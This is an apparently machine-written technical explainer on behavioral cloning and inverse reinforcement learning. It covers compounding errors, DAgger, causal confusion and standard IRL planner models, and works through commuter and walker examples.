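# Behavioral cloning and inverse reinforcement learning as uses of human demonstrations

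## Demonstrations, policies, rewards and models of people

Behavioral cloning and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) are two ways for a machine to learn from recordings of what people do. In behavioral cloning, a system learns to produce the action the person would probably have taken in a given situation. In IRL, a system infers a goal that would explain the person's actions, then works out for itself how to reach that goal. Roboticists call both imitation learning. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) give practical reasons for using recordings in their textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. Writing a goal as a formula is hard, a system that optimizes the formula may exploit whatever its designers got wrong, and letting a robot learn by trial and error can be expensive or dangerous. It is often easier for a person to demonstrate the task.

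People also make mistakes when they demonstrate a task. Behavioral cloning may copy those mistakes, while inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the person's goal, has to distinguish them from the actions that served the goal and can get this wrong.

### A drive home as a decision problem

Behavioral cloning and inverse reinforcement learning usually both start by modeling the demonstrator's task as a decision problem called a Markov decision process. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) gives the standard definition, which can be illustrated with a commuter driving home from the office. The process has a set of situations, such as being at the roundabout or on the ring road behind a truck, and a set of actions available in each, such as turning left or driving straight on. The environment dynamics are the probabilities with which actions lead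 from one situation to the next. For example, turning onto the ring road might lead to a clear road on three evenings out of four and a jam on the other. The reward function represents what the commuter wants by assigning a number to each situation and action, and in Skalse and Abate's version the number can also depend on the next situation. If she only wants to get home fast, each minute on the road could carry a reward of −1. The discount γ (gamma), a number above 0 and no larger than 1, sets how much later rewards shrink.

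"Markov" means that the next situation can depend only on the present one and the action, so the description of a situation has to contain everything that matters. If the commuter drives differently on Fridays, the description should include the day of the week. A recording that leaves it out will make her look more erratic than she is.

The total reward of a trip is the sum of its rewards, each one discounted by how late it comes:

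G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

Here s₀ is the first situation, a₀ is the action the commuter takes in it, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward received immediately, while with γ = 1 it counts in full.

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. An optimal policy has the highest average total reward. The value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the average total reward from taking action a in situation s and then following some policy, usually an optimal one. Suppose the commuter can choose at the roundabout between a bridge, which always takes 12 minutes, and the ring road, which takes 8 minutes when clear and 20 when jammed. If the ring road is jammed a quarter of the time, it averages 11 minutes. With a reward of −1 per minute and no discounting, the ring road's value is −11 and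 the bridge's is −12, so the optimal policy is to take the ring road.

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and the actions a person, called the demonstrator, took in them. An example is a commuter's phone log of one evening's drive. Gammelli and colleagues describe two common forms for such data, either whole sequences labeled with the task or conditions, or an unordered collection of situation–action pairs. Both forms record what the commuter did, but not why, and neither includes rewards.

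### What would she do, and what does she want?

Suppose that her phone holds fifty evenings, and that on 48 of them she took the bridge.

One use of the log is to learn what the commuter would do at the roundabout. Behavioral cloning treats this as ordinary prediction from examples, and the resulting cloned policy takes the bridge with a probability of about 0.96. This doesn't require knowing how often the ring road jams or that travel time matters to her. If the city closes the bridge, however, the cloned policy's behavior depends on how the fitted model happens to extrapolate, because none of the fifty evenings in the log included a closed bridge.

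The other use is to learn what the commuter is trying to achieve, and then to plan for it. For this, the system also needs the environment dynamics, because without them it can't tell what she gave up by avoiding the ring road. It needs a planner too, which is the assumed rule by which a person turns a reward function into a policy. The simplest assumption is that she plans perfectly and always picks the action with the highest value. In that case, minutes alone can't explain the 48 evenings, and the other two need a separate explanation, such as a missed turn. Her reward function must include something else, perhaps a view of the river worth more than a minute per trip. Once the system has that reward function, it can respond to a closed bridge by planning a new route that trades minutes against river views the way she supposedly does.

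But the same log fits a different commuter, who cares only about travel time and wrongly believes that the ring road jams every other evening. She estimates that it averages 14 minutes, so the bridge is the sensible choice for her. Both women would produce the same recordings, so the goal a system infers from the recordings depends partly on the planner its designer chose.

### Where the two methods came from

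Behavioral cloning grew out of work on self-driving vehicles. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a small neural network that took in a camera image of the road and put out a steering direction for a converted Chevy van. In his 1988 paper, *ALVINN*, he trained the network on 1,200 computer-generated road scenes, each paired with the turn that would bring the van to the center of the road. It drove a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus at half a meter per second. Later writers often credit behavioral cloning to this paper, as Sun and van der Schaar (2025) do in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, although the network did not learn from a human driver, which Pomerleau hoped to try next.

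Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) describes a network that learned to steer a van by adjusting itself to match a person's steering. The person drove at about 4 miles per hour for roughly five minutes. The network could then steer at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on parts of the road it had never seen. Pomerleau also identified the method's best-known weakness. A person who drives well never shows the network how to get back from the edge of the road, so one small error can lead to situations outside the recordings, and to more errors there.

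The same method now trains language models, the systems behind chatbots. Sun and van der Schaar show how to describe writing as a decision problem. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The dynamics are trivial because each chosen token joins the end of the text. After "The color of the sky", for example, the model might add "is" and then "blue". With a discount factor of γ = 1, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is worth as much as a correct answer of 300, while a smaller γ favors the shorter one. The reward function is missing, because there is no formula for scoring answers the way the rules of a game score a win.

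Developers get around this with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect answers that people have written and train the model to predict each next token. This is behavioral cloning, with the writers as demonstrators. Sun and van der Schaar classify the earlier pre-training on large bodies of text the same way. They classify the later training of a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers as IRL. That label is reasonable because the aim is to infer a reward from human behavior, but choosing between two finished answers is a different kind of evidence from a demonstration, in which the person does the task.

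About ten years after ALVINN, Russell (1998) introduced the idea of IRL in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. He asked whether an observer could reconstruct the reward function of a person or animal by watching its behavior, since the function isn't visible. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) defined the problem precisely as finding the reward functions for which a given behavior is optimal. They described the full set of reward functions that fit a given policy and offered three algorithms for finding one. This version assumes that the demonstrator never errs, which is a lot to assume about a person.

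In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) then turned the idea into a way of teaching skills. Their example was driving, where it is hard to specify exactly how a driver trades off the things they care about. So they assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights. For the commuter, the features might be minutes on the road and number of river crossings.

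### Two reasons to infer a reward

Ng and Russell had two uses in mind for IRL, acquiring a skill and finding out what reward a natural system is pursuing. Skalse and Abate later made the same distinction.

A machine can drive as well as an expert without knowing the expert's true reward function. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward, yet the policy it produces performs close to the expert as measured by that unknown reward. Because the reward is a weighted sum, if the machine's trips average the same number of minutes and river crossings as the commuter's, they earn the same average total whatever the weights are. But if the bridge closes, a machine that plans with the wrong weights may pick a detour the commuter would hate.

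Someone who wants to know what the commuter wants, however, needs the reward function itself. An assistant might infer from her log that she loves the river and start recommending riverside apartments. If she took the river route only because she overestimated traffic on the ring road, the assistant has misunderstood her, and it would have helped her more by mentioning that the ring road is usually quicker. It would still predict tomorrow's route correctly, so good predictions of behavior are weak evidence that the inferred goal is correct.

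Skalse and Abate had this second motive. They doubt that anyone will ever have a planner that matches real people exactly, except possibly in narrow domains, so they see the practical question as how wrong the planner can be before the inferred reward is wrong too.

### What counts as a model of a person

Some researchers would rather not build models of people into powerful AI systems. *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 post by Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, makes this case. It lists several dangers, including that people can't easily audit a system that has learned what they approve of. The post's definition of a "human model" is the useful part here.

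This definition of human modeling has two parts. The first covers models learned from expressions of human values, such as stated preferences, observed behavior or approval, or from the processes that generate those expressions. It includes IRL. The second covers approaches "modelling or imitating other aspects of human cognition or behaviour", even if they aren't meant to capture anyone's preferences. It includes behavioral cloning, so a system that imitates people counts as using a human model even if it never learns a reward function.

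Kumar and Garrabrant also distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures they use to judge what they want, such as approving of something because it looks good. A human model captures the procedures. Their example is a very accurate predictor of whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. It could predict every yes correctly and still be a poor guide to what people would want with more time and information. The commuter's log has the same limit, since it records the choices she made at the roundabout given her beliefs about traffic at the time.

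This definition of a human model is broad and has no notion of degree. It includes the 1991 version of ALVINN, which imitated a person's steering but had only five hidden units and held very little information about people. It also includes a language model fine-tuned on human-written answers, which holds vastly more. Comparing such systems therefore also requires knowing how much information about people each one holds, whether a designer wrote it in or the system learned it from data, and whether anyone can inspect it.

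Behavioral cloning and IRL both model the human, and one remaining question is which does so more. A cloned policy is itself a model of the demonstrator's behavior. IRL seems to rely more heavily on assumptions because someone has to choose an explicit planner.

Another question is how each method behaves when the demonstrator makes mistakes, which probably depends on the kind of mistake. Missing a turn one evening because of tiredness may have a different effect from overestimating the traffic every day for years.

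The last question is whether imitation avoids the need to model people. A designer who uses behavioral cloning never has to write down a theory of how the commuter thinks. Such a theory may be unnecessary, or the cloned policy may contain one anyway, in a form the designer didn't choose and can't easily read.

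## How behavioral cloning copies a policy and how its errors grow

If the demonstrator is competent and every recorded action is worth copying, including those from the commuter's two evenings on the ring road, any remaining error comes from the cloned policy. The policy can match the demonstrator almost perfectly on the recordings and still fail when it takes over the task, because its own actions then affect which situations it meets next.

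### Fitting a policy to recorded actions

Behavioral cloning looks for the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. For each recorded situation s and action a, a candidate policy π gives the action some probability π(a | s). Training minimizes the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

L(π) = −Σ log π(a | s)

The sum, usually called the log loss, runs over every situation–action pair in the demonstrations. An action to which the policy gave probability 1 adds nothing, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The loss therefore heavily penalizes a policy that gives a very low probability to something the demonstrator did.

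At the commuter's roundabout, the only number to fit is the probability p of taking the bridge. The loss is −48 log p − 2 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.96, the same value that came from counting her evenings. Counting works here because the same situation came up fifty times. Camera images almost never repeat, so a neural network has to estimate the probabilities. The developer splits the demonstrations into situation–action pairs, sets some aside, and starts with a network whose weights are random. The network computes a probability for each recorded action in a small batch of the remaining pairs. The training program then calculates how a slight change in each weight would change the loss, and moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this with more batches until the loss on the pairs set aside stops falling. If the action is a steering angle, a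 common alternative loss is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded angles.

This procedure uses no reward function, environment dynamics or planner. The dynamics can be left out even though they helped produce the recordings. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that minimizing the log loss is the same as finding the policy under which the whole recorded trips are most likely. The probability of a trip is a product of the policy's probability for each action and the dynamics' probability for each next situation. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the dynamics' part of the sum is the same for every candidate policy, so it doesn't affect which one has the lowest loss. The drawback is that the cloned policy has no information about where its own actions will lead.

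### How one mistake leads to others

Mislabeling one photograph doesn't make the next one harder to label, but a steering mistake changes what the driver sees next. Pomerleau had noticed this with his van, and *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how large the resulting errors can become.

Suppose a cloned policy picks the wrong action with an average probability of ε = 0.001 in the situations the demonstrator visits, and the task takes T = 100 steps. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the policy would make an average of Tε = 0.1 mistakes per trip, or one every ten trips. But suppose the first mistake takes the vehicle into a situation missing from the recordings, and the policy gets every step wrong from then on. The chance of a first mistake during the trip is at most Tε, and at most T steps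 can then be wrong, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most T × Tε = T²ε = 10.

Ross and Bagnell proved this bound in an earlier paper. In its general form, each step costs between 0 and 1, and J stands for the average total cost of a trip:

J(cloned policy) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε

Doubling the length of the task quadruples the number of ruined steps the bound allows. At 1,000 steps and the same error rate, the bound is 1,000 ruined steps, the whole trip, so it guarantees nothing.

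The bound describes the worst case, but errors do compound this way in some problems. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a system learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item. When it runs on its own, it uses its previous prediction instead, so one error spoils the predictions after it. With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 4.7 mistakes, which is less than half the bound but 47 times the number expected if mistakes were independent.

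More demonstrations don't necessarily help. Ross and colleagues had a person steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, and trained a simple controller to match the person's joystick input. Adding more laps by the same person did not reduce the number of times the kart fell off per lap. The laps were all much alike, and none showed how to recover from a mistake. They saw the same thing in Super Mario Bros., where the demonstrator was a planning program. The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped from farther back, so the data contained no examples of Mario standing right next to one.

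### Asking the person about the learner's situations

Ross and colleagues' solution is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It collects data in the situations that the cloned policy actually reaches:

1. The person does the task, and the developer trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. That policy does the task, and the system records the situations it gets into.
3. The person labels each of these situations with the action they would have taken.
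4. The developer adds the labeled situations to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on everything, and goes back to step 2.

After a fixed number of rounds, the developer keeps the policy that did best in validation. In early rounds, the person can also control some of the steps, because a very bad policy would otherwise fill the data with situations that a better one would never meet. On the kart track, with one lap of new data per round, the policy almost never fell off after five rounds, and never after fifteen.

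DAgger changes the bound to roughly

J(learned policy) ≤ J(demonstrator) + uTε

Here ε is the error rate in situations that the learned policies reach themselves, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. The formula comes from considering a trip on which the policy drives for a while and then the demonstrator takes over. Moving the handover one step earlier replaces one of the policy's decisions with the demonstrator's. The policy's decision was wrong with probability ε, and a wrong decision adds at most u, so the expected cost falls by at most uε. Moving the handover from the end of the trip to the start replaces all T decisions, which gives uTε.

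On a wide road, a small swerve might take three steps to recover from, so u = 3 and the extra cost in the example is 3 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.3 instead of 10. Beside a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before. The full theorem adds a small constant and requires the number of training rounds to grow roughly in proportion to uT. Its ε is the error of the best single policy on all the situations collected in those rounds, so ε will still be large if the model is too simple to learn both normal driving and recovery.

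DAgger requires a person to be available throughout training. Foster and colleagues note that this is often expensive or impossible, and that learning from a fixed set of recordings remains the dominant approach.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

Quadratic growth was the standard theoretical argument against plain cloning for more than a decade. Foster and colleagues showed that it results partly from how earlier authors analyzed the problem. The T²ε bound takes the error rate ε as given, but Foster and colleagues asked how many demonstrations the learner needs, which makes ε depend on the data. A longer demonstration contains more decisions to learn from, and the older analysis, which counted mismatched actions, did not account for this.

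Their argument compares whole trips. Take a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, and consider the chance that the cloned policy departs from the demonstrator anywhere along the way. Until the first departure, both have been through exactly the same situations. It therefore makes no difference whether the demonstrator drives and the policy would have disagreed somewhere, or the policy drives and the demonstrator would have. The two chances are equal, so the error on recorded trips carries over to the policy's own trips without growing by a factor of T. A departure can cost at most the total reward available on a trip, R. The log loss suits this argument because it estimates the probabilities of whole trips. With high probability,

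shortfall ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The shortfall is how much less reward, on average, the cloned policy earns than the demonstrator, n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With 550 candidates, δ = 0.05 and 8,000 demonstrations, the shortfall is at most about 1% of R, whether a trip has 100 steps or 10,000.

T doesn't appear in the formula, but the other terms can depend on it. If every step can give a reward of up to 1, then R equals T and the shortfall grows linearly with T, as it does with DAgger in favorable cases. If a policy also has separate parameters for every step, log |Π| grows with T too, and the shortfall grows quadratically. Sharing parameters across steps can keep log |Π| fixed as tasks get longer. A language model does this by using the same weights at every position in a text.

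The guarantee also requires the set of candidates to include the demonstrator's own policy. A demonstrator whose choices vary is harder to copy, and the main part of the shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n. When every step earns reward, getting within a fixed amount of such a demonstrator's total reward can take a number of demonstrations that grows with T². Human choices do vary, as when the commuter took the ring road twice in fifty evenings.

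If these conditions hold, no method that consults the demonstrator during training can beat cloning across all policy classes. DAgger can still do better in particular cases, such as when each step has its own parameters. It also helps when the demonstrator's first action is very hard to imitate but easy to make up for one step later, because a learner with access to the demonstrator can skip the hard action and learn the correction.

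Foster and colleagues tested the theory with neural networks as demonstrators, and gave the cloned policy the same architecture so that it could represent the demonstrator's. The performance gap between the clone and the demonstrator did not grow with task length in a simulated walking task or in the Atari game Beamrider. It did grow in a task about closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences required a more complex policy. These results fit the theory well, but they don't show that a network can represent a human demonstrator's policy. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) call the statistical picture for behavioral cloning "fairly complete", again on the condition that the policy class can express the demonstrator's behavior.

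### When the policy can't represent the demonstrator

This condition might fail for ordinary reasons, such as when the demonstrator relies on memory but the policy sees only the present moment, or when a small model has to imitate a large one. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens then, and its results also cover the next-token training of language models.

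When no candidate policy is perfect, a learner can at best come close to the best one available. Rohatgi and colleagues measured how close with the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to whole sequences. It is 0 when the policies agree completely and 2 when they never produce the same sequence. If the best candidate is 0.0001 from the demonstrator, cloning with the log loss on sequences of 1,000 steps can settle on a candidate about 0.1 away, ignoring constants. They proved that any method that adds up a loss step by step can end up farther from the demonstrator than the best candidate is, by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the sequence length T. This includes DAgger and similar algorithms, so asking the person for more labels doesn't remove the problem.

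Under plain log loss, an otherwise excellent policy has infinite loss if it gives probability zero to even one action the demonstrator took, so training will reject it in favor of a mediocre policy that gives every demonstrated action some probability. Rohatgi and colleagues fixed this by smoothing the loss. Their method needs the demonstrator's own probability for each action, which is available when one model copies another but not when the demonstrator is human.

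The recordings contain enough information to avoid the growth with T altogether, but a method that does so by comparing candidate policies on whole sequences is computationally impractical. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Rohatgi and colleagues showed that, for one simple family of sequence models, no efficient algorithm can reduce the factor that grows with T to a constant. With a vocabulary of two tokens, an efficient algorithm can divide that factor by any fixed number if it uses more computation.

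### Steering angles and other continuous actions

Foster and colleagues' guarantee also relies on the cloned policy often choosing exactly the same action as the demonstrator. This is possible when the policy chooses between a bridge and a ring road, or picks a token from a vocabulary. But when the action is a steering angle, the demonstrator may turn the wheel by 4.217 degrees and the policy by 4.216, and the two will almost never match exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) showed that more data can shrink the distance between the two actions toward zero while the rate of exact matches stays at zero. The policy's performance then depends on how these small differences develop over many steps.

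A cloned policy's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in stable systems. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed cases in which the effect of a disturbance dies out both without control and under the demonstrator's control. The demonstrator's policy is smooth and has no randomness. The cloned policy is also smooth, and any randomness it has is the same in every situation. After T steps, the cloned policy's error in use is at least 1.05^T times its training error, up to a constant factor and a ceiling. The value of 1.05^T is about 131 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200.

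This happens because the learner doesn't know the environment dynamics. Simchowitz and colleagues give a simplified version with a single number, the vehicle's offset from its course. Suppose that at each step the system multiplies the offset by either 1.1 or −1.1, and the demonstrator knows which and cancels any offset. If the demonstrator stays on course, the recordings contain no offset, so the learner can't tell from them which case is true. The learner has to pick a correction of k times the offset. With k = −1.1, the offset vanishes in one case and is multiplied by −2.2 in the other. With k = 0, it grows by a factor of 1.1 in both. No value of k makes the offset shrink in both cases.

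This simplified system is unstable, so the offset grows if the learner does nothing. In the full proof, which uses more dimensions, doing nothing would be safe but wouldn't match what the demonstrator does in the recordings. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system of this kind and found that, during training, the policies' loss on held-out recordings fell while their error in use rose. Random control signals did better than every policy they trained.

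The result applies to any method that learns from the recordings alone and produces this simple kind of policy, including inverse reinforcement learning without access to the environment. A learner that knew the dynamics could rule out the policies that make errors grow, but cloning doesn't use the dynamics. Still, these systems are worst cases built for a proof. Foster and colleagues' simulated walker also had continuous actions, and its performance didn't get worse on longer tasks. Errors can grow exponentially in a system that looks harmless, but neither paper establishes how common this is in real robots.

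### Copying the wrong cue

A cloned policy can also predict the recorded actions well but perform poorly in use because it relies on features that accompany the demonstrator's actions without causing them. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) describe this problem, called causal confusion, in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*.

In the most familiar example, the policy learns to copy the demonstrator's previous action. Suppose a developer gives a driving policy the last few moments of the recording as well as the current camera image, so that it can judge speed. The recording has ten readings per second, and in one minute the driver brakes once, for three seconds. A policy that repeats the previous action is wrong only when the braking starts and when it ends, which is two readings out of 600, so it is right 99.7% of the time. But if this policy takes over a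 car that isn't braking, it will never brake.

*Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) gives the same explanation, that successive actions in demonstrations are highly correlated. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and describes it as a widespread form of causal confusion. More demonstrations of the same kind won't solve it, because their actions are correlated too.

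Missing information can make causal confusion worse. If the commuter brakes for a child the camera can't see, nothing in the image explains her action, and her previous action may be the best predictor left. But causal confusion can also occur without hidden information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) identified the problem. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), the learner in the 2019 paper had access to everything the demonstrator saw, but had no information about which parts of it influenced the demonstrator's actions.

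The fix depends on whether the child is visible in the image. If so, DAgger should help. When the policy drives on without braking, the person labels the situation "brake", and the data then includes a case in which braking doesn't follow earlier braking. If the child isn't in the image, the policy has nothing to connect the label to, and the car needs a better camera.

The 2019 paper proposed training policies for many hypotheses about which inputs matter, then acting in the environment to find out which is right. It tested this only in simplified, synthetic settings. Pfrommer and colleagues vary the starting situation to find irrelevant inputs, which they then hide from the policy. Their method doesn't require questioning the demonstrator, and they tested it on two small control problems. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked during the task, which the actions alone don't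 contain. These records steer the policy toward the parts of the image that mattered to the demonstrators.

Learning a reward doesn't automatically avoid causal confusion. The survey describes a study of three robot tasks in which reward functions learned from people's preferences still showed it after many comparisons.

### What robot developers do about these failures

Many current robot policies use action chunking, in which the policy predicts a short sequence of actions and the robot carries them out before the policy decides again. Simchowitz and colleagues tried chunks of four and eight actions on the difficult system from their proof. Ordinary cloning's error grew quickly. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually turning random noise into a plausible movement, did better, and chunking improved it further. They think chunking helped because the system is stable when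 left alone, and during a chunk the policy can't react to its own small errors and so can't amplify them. That explanation wouldn't cover systems that are unstable without control, such as a robot balancing on one leg. For some unstable systems, they proved that errors can grow exponentially under any policy learned only from recordings.

The robot also can't respond to surprises in the middle of a chunk. If a cup moves after the camera has located it, a robot that finishes its planned reach may miss it. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that if a robot acts while computing its next decision, the developer must choose when new observations should replace the earlier sequence of actions.

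Another approach is to collect broader data. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that simple cloning avoids exponential error growth if the demonstrations spread out enough around the usual path and the demonstrator's control is stabilizing. Adding small random disturbances during recording can produce this spread, because the recordings show the demonstrator correcting them. Gao and colleagues report that robots now learn from demonstrations on different robot bodies, from simulation, and from feedback during real use. This breadth differs from spread around the usual path, so a thousand clean demonstrations on ten kinds of robot may still contain few examples of a gripper recovering from a bad approach.

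Human corrections provide such examples directly, and Simchowitz and colleagues say that developers have widely adopted DAgger. Corrections are hard to collect on physical machines, though. Gao and colleagues point out that real attempts take time, equipment and often a person's effort to supervise or reset the robot, and that a failure can break something or leave the robot unable to continue its original plan.

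## How inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behavior

Unlike cloning, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has to account for where actions lead. For example, suppose a walker has two ways home from the bus stop. The dry path takes five steps, and the other takes three, one of them through mud. In the recordings, the walker takes the dry path 90% of the time. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, and a muddy step has an additional penalty of m. The task is to infer m.

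### Guess, plan, compare, adjust

Most IRL algorithms, as Gammelli and colleagues describe them, alternate between updating the reward and updating the policy. For the walker, the whole procedure looks like this:

1. Guess a reward function, for example m = 0, so that mud costs nothing extra.
2. Compute what the assumed planner would do under that reward. With m = 0, the muddy path is simply two steps shorter, so the planner mostly takes it.
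3. Compare this with the demonstrations, in which the walker mostly took the dry path.
4. Adjust the reward to shrink the difference, here by raising m.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the planner's behavior matches the walker's or gets no closer.
6. Plan with the final reward, in the same environment or in a new one.

The planner in step 2 models the person, including the person's mistakes, but step 6 doesn't have to use that planner. For example, a system can assume that the walker sometimes picks the worse path and still take the better one itself every time.

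Step 6 is also the reason to infer a reward, as the commuter's closed bridge showed. In Gammelli and colleagues' example, a robot that learns from an expert's routes across a city might find that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and it can look for such roads anywhere in the city. The reward can also be useful to a robot whose body or abilities differ from the expert's, when copying the expert's actions would be a mistake.

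### Why the loop needs the environment

Step 2 is a planning problem, so it requires knowing what each action leads to. If these outcomes are known and there are few situations, a program can work backwards from the last step, where the value of an action is just its reward. One step earlier, the value is the reward plus the average value of the situations the action might lead to, and so on back to the start.

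Often the environment's dynamics can't be written down. IRL then has to learn a model of the environment or work from samples, according to the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018). A sampling method tries a policy in the real environment or a simulator, scores the results with the current reward guess, and improves the policy. Sun and van der Schaar note that imitation learning and IRL methods commonly assume unlimited trials of this kind. Methods that have only recorded demonstrations can't find out what would have happened after an action the demonstrator never took.

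Planning again after every change to the reward takes a lot of computation, which has influenced the methods people use. Bayesian IRL assigns a probability to every reward function that could explain the data. This gives a more complete answer, but according to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022), Bayesian methods had worked only in fairly simple environments when the primer was written. Methods that look for a single reward function using the maximum causal entropy planner, described below, had by then scaled to simulated robots with continuous movements.

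### Three standard planners

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that most current IRL algorithms assume one of three planners. In the formulas, Q\*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

**Perfect optimality** means that the demonstrator only ever takes the best action:

π(a | s) > 0 only if Q\*(s, a) = max Q\*(s, a′), where the maximum is over all actions a′

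Under this planner, the walker always takes the muddy path if m is below 2 and the dry one if m is above 2. A 90/10 split is possible only if m is exactly 2, which makes the walker indifferent between the paths. If the designer treats the muddy walks as slips and throws them out, any m above 2 fits the remaining walks equally well.

**Boltzmann rationality** allows for mistakes, and makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones:

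π(a | s) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s, a′))

The sum runs over all actions a′ available in s. The larger β (beta) is, the more reliably the person picks the better action. Suppose one route is better than another by 1. With β = 0 the person picks at random, with β = 1 they take the better route 73% of the time, and with β = 5 more than 99% of the time.

**Maximum causal entropy**, which Ziebart introduced, describes a person who maximizes reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices varied:

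average of Σ γᵗ [R(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(sₜ))]

H is the entropy of the choice, a measure of its randomness. It is 0 when the person always does the same thing and about 0.69 when they toss a coin between two actions. The weight α sets how much the bonus counts. The policy that maximizes this total has the same form as a Boltzmann policy, with 1/α in the place of β, but it uses a "soft" value in place of Q\*:

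π(a | s) = exp(Q_soft(s, a)/α) / Σ exp(Q_soft(s, a′)/α)

Q_soft(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × average of V_soft(s′)

V_soft(s) = α log Σ exp(Q_soft(s, a)/α)

Here s′ is the next situation. V_soft replaces the value of the best action with a smoothed maximum over the values of all the actions, which is higher when several actions are good.

So the two noisy planners can favor different choices. Suppose a left turn leads to a single path with a reward of −5, and a right turn leads to another fork with two paths that have a reward of −5.5 each. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational walker turns left 62% of the time. With α = 1, a maximum causal entropy walker turns right 55% of the time, because two acceptable paths together count for more than one slightly better path. Skalse and Abate suggest that a real person might behave similarly. Someone with limited time to think may prefer a direct train to a slightly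 faster route with several connections, since the faster plan fails if they miss one.

### What "causal" rules out

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains that "causal" means each choice depends only on what has happened so far. In an environment without chance events, the maximum causal entropy planner with α = 1 follows each path with probability proportional to exp(total reward of the path). This is the earlier method called maximum entropy IRL.

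Gleave and Toyer warn that the planner becomes risk-seeking if the simple form is applied to uncertain environments by multiplying each path's weight by the probability of its chance events. Gammelli and colleagues' textbook gives this formula.

The commuter's ring road takes 8 minutes when clear, which is three evenings in four, and 20 when jammed. The simple formula gives it a weight of 0.75 × exp(−8) + 0.25 × exp(−20), the same as a trip that always takes about 8.3 minutes. If a jam lasted three hours, the figure would still be 8.3, although the average trip would take 51 minutes, because the formula treats the driver as if she could choose to have a clear road. If she sensibly took the 12-minute bridge instead, an IRL algorithm built on this formula would infer that she must like the bridge for some other reason. The causal version averages over the jams before she chooses, so it gives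 the ring road a value of −51 and predicts that she will take the bridge.

### Which way to adjust the reward

Step 4 of the loop needs a direction in which to change the reward. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a), there is a neat answer. Here φ lists the features of a step, such as whether it is muddy, and θ lists their weights. A planner makes the demonstrations more or less probable depending on θ, and the aim is to find the weights that make them most probable. The direction of steepest improvement is

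gradient = demonstrator's average feature totals − planner's average feature totals

where a feature total is the discounted sum of a feature over a trip.

In an environment without chance events, the log-probability of a recorded path is θ · f(path) − log Z, where f(path) is the path's feature totals and Z is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all possible paths. The gradient of the first term with respect to θ is f(path), the demonstrator's totals. The gradient of log Z is the average of f over all paths, weighted by their probability under the planner. The gradient of the log-probability is therefore the demonstrator's totals minus the planner's average totals. Gleave and Toyer show that the same formula holds in environments with chance events when the planner uses maximum causal entropy, if there are enough demonstrations to reflect the true dynamics.

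In the walker's case, the relevant feature is the number of muddy steps per walk, which averages 0.1 in the demonstrations. With m = 0, the planner takes the muddy path 88% of the time and averages 0.88 muddy steps, so the gradient is −0.78. The weight on mud should therefore go down, which means raising m. If each update moves m by twice the difference, m takes the values 0, 1.6, 2.6, 3.1, 3.4 and so on, and settles when the planner also averages 0.1 muddy steps.

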